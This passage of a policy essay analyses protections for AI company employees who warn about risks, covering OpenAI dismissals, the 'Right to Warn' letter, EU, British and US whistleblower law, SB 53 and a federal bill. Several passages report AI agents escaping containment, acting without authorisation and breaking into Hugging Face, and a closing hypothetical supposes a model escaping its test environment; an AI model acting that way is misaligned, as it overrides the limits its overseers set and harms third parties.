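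Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. They had all posted on X in September about safety or about slowing down AI development, but so had many of their colleagues, and OpenAI had officially supported the petition on the subject. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Their opinions alone therefore don't explain the firings well. Korbak and Balesni's unusually close contact with outsiders better explains why those two were fired, whether OpenAI was punishing legitimate contact or they had shared too much.

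The case resembles Aschenbrenner's in several ways. He and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outside researchers. The three also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody had put this allegation to them. OpenAI may be using its information rules against troublesome safety staff, or safety staff may break those rules more often because their work brings them into contact with outsiders. Figures on how OpenAI treats similar lapses by engineers and salespeople would help distinguish these explanations, but it has not published any.

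The researchers' request for written rules makes sense whatever the reason for the dismissals. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The request is more modest than the third principle, since it would leave OpenAI free to decide what to allow, but written rules would let someone in Korbak's position check a message against them before sending it.

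### Staff who do speak

There is also evidence that staff at these companies speak openly, some of it from the dismissed researchers. They wrote that until their last week they could raise concerns, disagree openly and consult independent experts, and that OpenAI encouraged this. This part of their letter is credible because they had good reason to describe the company more harshly. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood access to records it could have withheld.

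The July petition is the largest example. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

Some employees went beyond the common text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote under his own name that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll worried that efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment might not keep up with the pace of new models. OpenAI let these comments stand next to its chief scientist's signature, which it would not have done if it punished every public warning.

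Meta's employees are a more interesting case than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed the petition. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the petition on the day of its release and called the idea of centralised control more dangerous. Yet Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had signed it. They may not have known what Zuckerberg would write, but their names remained on the list.

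However, the petition tests the first principle, which covers freedom of opinion, more than the third. Gao could call the race deadly without revealing anything about OpenAI, and none of the signatories had to describe a skipped test or a private decision.

In September 2026 an OpenAI employee anonymously told *Time* that from the outside the Hugging Face incident looked like a warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In a letter to OpenAI that month, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark and demanded a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The remark revealed nothing about how the agents worked, so the third principle would have let the employee make it openly.

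Other people have waited until they left to speak out. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and objected in a *New York Times* essay to the company's approach to advertising in ChatGPT. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and their warnings about the direction of AI drew lawmakers' attention. Both reached a large audience, though Hitzig was criticising plans that OpenAI had already announced, and the Anthropic researcher was reacting to an incident at another company. Each also gave up a job to speak, and lost the access needed to check whether anything had changed.

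## The fourth principle: going public when other channels fail

Under the fourth principle, a company would not punish a current or former employee who publishes confidential information about a risk after other ways of raising it have failed. The signatories attached conditions to this request, but it still drew more criticism than the other three.

### The rule and its conditions

Put in order, the rule in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* works as follows:

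1. If an adequate anonymous process reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, the employee uses it first.
2. If that process fails, she may go public, and the company does not retaliate.
3. If no adequate process exists, she keeps her freedom to go to the public straight away.
4. In every case, she avoids releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

The third of these conditions has mattered most in practice. No frontier AI company is known to send employees' reports to a regulator and an independent body as well as to its board. If an adequate process must include all three recipients, as the wording suggests, an employee of any of these companies could go public today under the principle without reporting to anyone first.

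Saunders gives an example in which a company's policy gives the company 30 days to say how it will address a concern. An employee called Eve reports a concern through the anonymous process and hears nothing for 30 days. She then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. If Eve were the researcher whose company changed a model and did not retest it, she could tell the reporter that the tests are missing without explaining the change.

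The outcome depends on the details, as the table shows by changing one at a time:

| Change to the example | May Eve go public? |
|---|---|
| None: 30 days pass in silence | Yes |
| The company has no adequate process | Yes, on the first day |
| She skips an adequate process | No |
| She wants to publish the whole test log when one sentence would do | Yes, but without the log |
| On day 29 the company replies that it has considered the matter and will go ahead | Unclear |
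| The release is ten days away | Apparently not until 20 days after it |

The lack of an exception for emergencies in the last row is probably an oversight, since the signatories were worried about catastrophes. Saunders's example of misuse doesn't fully settle the third row. Eve, the employee in his example, ignores the anonymous process and posts a "Twitter rant" that includes intellectual property. She breaks two conditions, so it is unclear how a company should treat someone who skipped the process but revealed very little.

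### What the signatories left open

The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the company decides, it can call any hotline adequate and any reply a success, but if the employee decides, she can go public whenever she dislikes the answer. The independent expert body would be a sensible judge, but if the company has not set up the process, there may be no such body to ask.

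Saunders writes that companies should not retaliate against people who "raise a concern to the public claiming the process has failed". Under that wording, an employee only has to claim that the process has failed, whereas the letter protects people only after other processes "have failed".

Eve could also be wrong. A colleague may have repeated the safety tests over a weekend without her hearing about it, or the company may have replied on day 20 through its anonymous website, but she had lost her password. The letter doesn't require her to have good reasons for her belief, and it doesn't say whether she would lose its protection over an honest mistake. Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern doesn't settle this, because even a bad argument that a system could cause harm would meet it.

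Trade secrets are the third gap. The third principle explicitly protects them, but the fourth does not. Saunders reads the fourth as covering "All Confidential Information related to a concern", and his definition of confidential information includes trade secrets. On his reading, an employee could publish a trade secret if she had no other way to make the danger clear. For example, if she warns that a new technique makes a model harder to monitor and the company denies it, she may be unable to prove her point without describing the technique.

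The third and fourth principles also conflict. The missing tests are not a trade secret, so under the third principle Eve could tell the public about them without reporting them first. Under the fourth, she should start with the anonymous process if an adequate one exists. Saunders's reading suggests that the two could be reconciled by letting employees discuss ordinary confidential information at any time, but reveal trade secrets only as a last resort. The signatories would have avoided some of the criticism if they had written this down.

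### Achiam's objections

Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI research scientist who defended the company's informal tolerance of public warnings, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist. But in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, he objected that the signatories wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement".

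This exaggerates the rule itself, because the signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate process first and reveal no more than necessary. It more accurately describes the rule's immediate effect. In June 2024 no company had a process that met the letter's description, so an employee's own judgement of what was necessary would have been almost the only limit on disclosure.

According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler both answered that the letter was meant to create a procedure people would actually use. A company that disliked its employees' freedom to go public could end it by setting up a proper channel. Saunders added that if other processes are "fair and responsive", nobody should ever need the last resort. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI, at least, would probably not build such a channel unless not doing so had consequences.

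But the incentive works only on a company that has already accepted the fourth principle. A company that wants neither a reporting channel nor public disclosures can refuse to adopt the principle. OpenAI's policy still lists media leaks as misconduct.

Achiam's second objection was that disclosing a frontier AI company's confidential information can be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions. For example, Saunders later told the Senate about weak access controls at OpenAI. An engineer who published the details before OpenAI fixed the problem would have helped anyone who wanted to steal its models, while giving the same details to a regulator would have been far less dangerous. The signatories' condition about unnecessary disclosure addresses this risk, but it relies on an employee under stress to recognise which details are harmful.

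The third objection was that product staff would exclude employees who announced that they might block a launch or criticise it afterwards. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings", Achiam told the signatories. If he is right, the fourth principle could make companies less safe, because the people most likely to notice a danger would be the last to hear about it.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this didn't have to happen. Colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch. She said they did not want to go ahead if there was a serious problem, and "they trust me to be reasonable".

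Her experience shows that a product team can welcome someone who may stop a launch from inside the company, which answers half of the objection. But nothing she described involved publishing confidential information, and her colleagues may have trusted her partly because they did not expect her to publish any. Mowshowitz made the same distinction. He thought anyone who believes a launch is seriously unsafe has a duty to try to stop it "in the room", but that breaking confidentiality needs a much stronger reason.

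Achiam later gave some evidence that speech can feel dangerous even when it reveals nothing confidential. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation tactics to undermine a Californian AI safety bill. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly in a personal capacity, beginning "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). This did not contradict his earlier claim that staff could speak freely about the dangers of AGI, because he was discussing the company's political conduct.

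### Dismissal, equity and lawsuits

Mowshowitz took a position between Achiam and the signatories. He called the first three principles "entirely uncontroversial", though he doubted companies would manage the third. He wrote that the fourth was "asking a lot". He disagreed that it would give staff carte blanche, but thought implementing it in full would do more harm than good, because the threat of disclosure would itself cause a lot of damage.

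Mowshowitz preferred what he called a "true honor system", in which confidentiality would remain the rule and an employee who believed the danger was great enough would break it and accept the consequences. He described this as a duty to warn instead of a right to warn. He thought any sensible version of the fourth principle would have to include a warning that "you had better be right and God help you if you're wrong".

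This system's advantage is that a heavy penalty discourages people from leaking over minor disagreements. But the penalty most discourages those with the most to lose. A wealthy researcher with weak evidence may speak, while a colleague with better evidence, a mortgage and a work visa stays silent. The system also works badly when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is before an accident. An employee who thinks there is a one in five chance of serious harm has an important warning to give, even though the harm probably won't happen.

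Mowshowitz softened the principle by treating dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit for damages as separate punishments. He thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people for raising concerns publicly.

There are good reasons to treat dismissal, cancellation of vested equity and lawsuits differently. A company that dismisses someone for publishing its secrets may be protecting itself, since she would otherwise keep learning them. Cancelling her vested equity doesn't protect the company, because she earned it through past work. A lawsuit can recover the company's loss if she has published a valuable trade secret, but the damages could also ruin her and frighten others.

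Hilton pointed out that OpenAI employees had signed agreements on joining under which they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. OpenAI withdrew that clause, and Hilton credited it for doing so, but he said employees might still fear dismissal and a claim for damages.

If a company gave up lawsuits and claims on equity but could still fire people, former employees would get most of what the fourth principle offers them. Current employees would get much less, because they could still lose their salary, their unvested equity and their access to the information that let them notice the problem. This would encourage people to resign before speaking out, as several OpenAI researchers have already done.

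### Going to the press under existing law

Several legal systems already have rules for employees who take confidential information to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, is the closest parallel to the fourth principle. Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* has a similar structure and is relevant to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

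| | Fourth principle | EU directive | British act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from AI | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including acts that defeat its purpose | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety, among others |
| Usual first step | An adequate anonymous process | A report to an authority, directly or after one to the employer | A report to the employer or an official recipient |
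| When that step has failed | Not defined | No appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases for an authority | No fixed period; going public must be reasonable |
| Going public at once | If no adequate process exists | Imminent or manifest danger to the public, or an authority likely to be ineffective or expose her to retaliation | Exceptionally serious failure, or reasonable fear of punishment for reporting |
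| If she is mistaken | Not stated | Protected if she had reasonable grounds | Protected if she reasonably believed it was substantially true |

Suppose that releasing Eve's model without new tests would break EU law. If an authority received her report on the first day, calling a reporter on day 31 would probably be too early, since the authority may have three months or more to respond. But if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the release could cause irreversible damage, she could go public immediately. Under the directive, employees therefore have to wait longer than in Saunders's example in ordinary cases but can go public sooner in an emergency, which is a better arrangement for a dangerous release.

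A polite reply on day 29 would not necessarily stop her from going public either. The test under the directive is whether anyone took "appropriate action", and a court can decide that if she and the company disagree. If she shows that she made a protected disclosure and then suffered some harm at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. She keeps her protection even if she revealed a trade secret, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. Someone who knowingly publishes false information faces penalties.

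The directive's main limit is that it doesn't cover dangers that neither break a rule nor defeat the purpose of one. In August 2026 it began to apply to breaches of the EU's AI Act, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might implement this late. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with providers of general-purpose models report breaches anonymously and answer questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The tool gives employees one of the outside recipients that the signatories wanted, for breaches of the AI Act.

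The British act covers dangers that break no law if someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". That could cover a model that will probably give people harmful medical advice. It fits a small chance of catastrophe less well, because a disaster with a 5% chance is not likely in the ordinary sense.

An employee who goes to the press after her employer has ignored her is protected only if she is not acting for personal gain and her disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. These include who receives the information, how serious the danger is and what the employer did about her earlier report. Eve would be in a stronger position if she spoke to an experienced reporter than if she posted the test log on a public forum. She would lose protection if publishing the information was itself a crime.

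Neither law allows a company to contract out of these rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a company can neutralise a whistleblower law with a broad nondisclosure agreement unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable.

European human rights law has gone further in protecting disclosures about legal conduct. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave journalists confidential documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. A court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

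*Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg* (Voorhoof, 2023) lists the six criteria the judges weighed: whether Halet had other channels, whether the information was authentic, whether he acted in good faith, the public interest, the harm to his employer and the severity of the punishment. Internal reporting is normally the best first step, but not always. The law firm De Bandt notes that the tax arrangements were legal, so the judges saw no point in making Halet complain first to his superiors, who could hardly have been expected to stop his employer's normal business.

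This reasoning would help an AI company employee who objects to a deliberate policy, such as a decision never to test certain models. It would help Eve less, because the missing tests may be a mistake that her superiors would correct if she told them. The judgment also binds states, not companies, and it does not bind the United States.

American law gives less protection to people who go to the press. The aircraft maker Boeing dismissed two auditors for breaking its rules on media contact after they gave company information to a reporter. The auditors relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies. They argued that a newspaper report might eventually lead Congress or a regulator to the information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

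The federal appeals court that covers California and other western states rejected this argument. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, Silverman (2011) based the decision on the express terms of the act, which protects reports to three kinds of recipient. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Holds That SOX Whistleblower Provisions Do Not Protect Leaks* summarises these as federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. The ruling covers only one law, but it illustrates why a company's promise would matter more to an employee in San Francisco than to one in Paris or London.

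### Which objections a narrower rule would meet

A better version of the fourth principle could borrow from these laws. An employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and showed a serious danger. She would first report it to an outside body and wait for a fixed period, unless the danger was imminent. If she then went public, she would withhold any technical detail that could help a thief or an attacker, and give it only to the outside body. The company would promise not to sue her or interfere with her equity, and an independent party would decide whether it could dismiss her.

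This would answer most of the complaint about carte blanche. The employee would still make the first decision herself, but she would know that someone might later examine her reasons. It would also answer Mowshowitz's doubt that a promise not to retaliate can be credible, provided the company wrote the promise into contracts that a court or arbitrator could enforce.

Disclosure would be less dangerous, but some risk would remain. An employee may not realise that a detail is useful to an attacker, and nobody can withdraw information once it is public. The outside body could reduce this risk if it were able to check her statement within a few days, before she releases it.

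A narrower rule would do least to stop managers from keeping safety staff out of meetings. The EU directive prohibits ostracism and changes to someone's duties as punishment for a report, but Achiam was worried about managers who exclude people before they have reported anything, which isn't retaliation under the directive. Excluding safety staff would help managers less than he supposed, though, because the fourth principle covers all employees. The engineers and product staff still in the meeting would have the same right to go public.

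## Warning about dangers that are not illegal: existing law and new bills

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appealed to employers partly because its signatories expected little help from the law. It said that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". This was largely true for an engineer in San Francisco in June 2024.

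### The law in June 2024

Most of OpenAI's staff would have relied on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers every industry. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to Californian employment law by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, an employer may not punish an employee for giving information to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate, if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a breach of a law or regulation. She can be wrong about the breach, but she must reasonably believe there was one, so the section doesn't protect a warning that a lawful product is dangerous.

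The section also leaves out contractors, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Frontier AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and attack them to find weaknesses, so some of the people best placed to notice a danger could not use the section even to report a crime.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" without naming a broken law, but that laws for the private sector generally deal with specific kinds of wrongdoing. Some industries are exceptions. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that railway workers can report "hazardous safety or security conditions", and the San Francisco Public Press found comparable protection in federal laws on aviation and motor vehicles. New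 York protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety in any industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California.

The signatories' claim was therefore too broad for whistleblower law in general, but accurate for their own industry. The exceptions also support their case, because American legislators have long protected warnings about lawful hazards in industries they already considered dangerous, and nobody had yet done this for AI.

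Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical case to test how wide the gap was. A routine evaluation shows that someone could prompt a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Some American criminal laws are so broad that a creative prosecutor might find a suitable charge after a disaster, but nobody could be sure beforehand. An employee who reported the results to a government agency and lost her job would have to go to court to find out whether the law had protected her. That uncertainty would discourage many people from reporting.

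### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC runs the best-known federal programme for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. Its Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. The rule also applies to private companies, and a company can break it through the wording of a contract even if it never enforces that contract.

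One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI in June 2024. On 1 July they followed this with a seven-page letter asking the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
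- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- obliged employees to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- made employees give up the payments that the government offers to whistleblowers.

The last two allegations fit the General Release that OpenAI gave to departing staff in 2024. The allegation about consent probably concerns other documents, such as the agreements employees signed when they joined, because the release expressly let people give information to government agencies.

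The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make the company tell past and present employees that they could report to the agency anonymously. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

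This was only a partial answer, because an employee who compares a reassuring policy with a restrictive contract can't be sure which one applies, and removing one clause did not settle whether the old agreements had been lawful. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR under the same rule even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether an investigation had begun. No finding or penalty against OpenAI has become public since. That is weak evidence that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC can close an investigation without announcing it and has also become more lenient. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for breaking the rule. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000, which Morrison Foerster's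 *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes as much less than many earlier penalties.

Even a complete victory would have left most of the gap open, because the rule protects only reports about securities. An employee with a safety concern has to present it as a matter for investors, for example by arguing that her company misled them about its testing. If the company has told investors frankly about the danger, she has nothing to report under the rule. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, AI workers must rely on patchy state laws or make their concerns relevant to the SEC.

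### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least three letters that summer. In July, five senators, including Schatz and Luján, asked how the company would keep its safety commitments and whether it would publish assessments of models it had already released. Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that he promised OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, with specific exceptions.

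Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblowing, wrote to OpenAI the next day to ask for its revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. This question was a good test of the allegation about consent, because any such request would show that employees believed they needed permission.

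Altman replied on X that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, and a spokesperson said this covered "all current and former employees", according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Kwon's version was more accurate, since OpenAI had kept the mutual agreements in place. Grassley's office said the company had not yet provided the documents his staff first requested in July.

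On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent OpenAI a letter asking how many reports its anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one (Senator Warren's office, 2024). OpenAI still publishes no such figures. The company had told the senators that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan also asked whether the handbook or the employment agreements would prevail if they conflicted.

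### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties. LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Both numbers have probably risen as companies have trained bigger models.

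The law expands protection in two ways. First, it imposes new obligations on companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Under section 1102.5, any employee who reasonably believes that her company has broken one of these rules can now report it. Staff can thus enforce a company's published safety promises, which is close to what Hilton wanted from the four principles.

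Second, SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no rule, but only from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet three conditions:

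1. It is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. All of the harm would come from a single incident.
3. The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

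Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model fails the first condition, since tens of millions of dollars is far below a billion. It also fails the third, because people would be directing its attacks. The employee's best argument would be that the company misrepresented its test results. If that amounted to a false statement about how the company followed its own framework, she could report it as a breach of SB 53, whether or not she was a covered employee.

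A covered employee may report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee who has the power to act on it. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. They must update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors each quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee accuses. This gives legal force to part of the second principle. However, the reports don't go to a regulator or an independent body, and LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly prohibit a company from trying to identify the sender. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there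 is a danger, but she has a claim against retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

If the company retaliates against an employee, she first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters when a company gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did with Beiermeister. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action will frighten other employees. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers meagre for companies of this size. A successful lawsuit for damages and legal fees would cost them much more.

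Nobody knows exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only the specialists who deal with catastrophic risks. The requirement that companies notify covered employees of their rights may help settle this in practice. Companies must do this either through permanent notices at work or in writing once a year. A company that chooses written notices has to decide whom to send them to, and anyone who receives one has good evidence that her employer considers her covered.

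### The September amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected many more people. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that covered employees and contractors of large developers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also included board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, amendments limited the protections to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

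Several early supporters objected to the narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict that a safety problem would cause enough damage. The state's expert panel had recommended in June that the law also protect contractors and third parties.

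SB 53 protects warnings made before harm occurs, and the Public Press misread the law when it reported otherwise. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers. The law defines the dangers they may report as risks, so the harm need not have happened yet. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, was therefore right when he told the newspaper that it applied "before or after" harm, although he seemed unsure of the details.

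Rosenberg's complaint is better, though she overstated it by saying that an employee must "demonstrably prove" the scale of the damage, when reasonable cause is enough. An employee may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but no sensible way to estimate whether it would injure 20 people or 200. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage people from reporting for this reason, and notes that New York's law can apply to a danger to one person.

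Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies worried about their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly. The point about trade secrets is weak, because SB 53 protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials who pass them on must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets. The worry about unfair use is stronger. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report first, and the company would then face a high standard of proof. But section 1102.5 already created that problem for any California employee's report of lawbreaking, and the state has tolerated it.

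The public has no full account of who asked for the changes. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic later supported the law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced a federal bill, S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of them was Brian Schatz, who had led the five senators writing to OpenAI the year before. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of three things:

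- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The third would close much of the gap the signatories described. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list the ways a model might cause harm. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. The phrase would still exclude vague fears, and Bullock and Arnold expect that reports about highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

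As worded, the bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Read literally, it might not cover the first report from the employee who discovers a danger, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. A court would probably still protect an employee who promptly told her supervisor, since the bill covers internal reports and it would be perverse to exclude the most useful one. The sponsors could easily remove the doubt by also protecting reports of the danger itself.

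The table compares the bill with Californian law:

| | Section 1102.5 | What SB 53 adds | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in June 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Proposed |
| People covered | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| Dangers that break no law | None | Catastrophic risks | Substantial and specific dangers that the company has failed to address |
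| Outside recipients | Government and law enforcement agencies | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress |
| Reports to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. Suppose a company dismissed an engineer on a salary of $400,000 and she won her case 18 months later. She would have lost $600,000 in pay, so she would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest.

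Equity could matter more to an employee than salary. The bill doesn't mention equity, but it prohibits discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. That might protect a former employee whose company excluded her from share sales because she had reported a danger to a regulator. Under the bill, the government would not pay her for the information, whereas the SEC can pay whistleblowers.

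No contract could remove these rights, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into arbitration first, as OpenAI's 2024 exit papers would have done. Bullock and Arnold stress that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its old terms left every other company free to propose similar ones. The bill would make such terms unenforceable against reports to the government, but a company could still forbid its employees to talk to journalists.

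The bill has broad support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. The bill was still with that committee in July 2026, 14 months after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

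In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. S. 1792 had covered contractors from the start, although they described this coverage as an improvement made by the amendment. Submitting an amendment does not add it to the bill. The Congressional Record shows two of Grassley's other amendments to the same bill lying "on the table", where they stay unless the Senate takes them up.

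The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues called it progress only "to an extent". In August 2026 the bill, the amendment and the draft were all still proposals. Congress usually completes the defence bill in December, and its negotiators can drop an amendment from the final text without a separate vote.

Federal action could also reduce protection. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, had also led an effort to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing its own protections, employees in California could be left with roughly the protection they had when the letter appeared.

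### A model that might escape

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the model escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Suppose an engineer who builds test environments concludes in June that a model could escape from one. She tells her manager, who continues the tests anyway. She then writes to California's attorney general.

Under the law of June 2024 she would have had a weak case. The tests were lawful as far as she knew, and section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation, not those who predict one. Her case would have been stronger after the escape. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that the intrusion may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. An employee could reasonably have believed the same and reported it, but by then it would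 have been too late to prevent the intrusion.

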